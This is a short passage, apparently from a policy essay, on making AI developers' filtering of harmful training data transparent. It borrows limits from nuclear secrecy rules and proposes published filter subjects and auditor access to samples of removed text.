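The nuclear rules also forbid secrecy for purposes such as preventing embarrassment. A developer could adopt the same limits for its filters, publish the subjects it removes and its reasons, and let auditors inspect samples of the removed text. Publishing the full list of removed nuclear passages would draw attention to them, so the public would have to rely partly on the auditors. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained exactly what they removed,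 how much, or how they checked the result.
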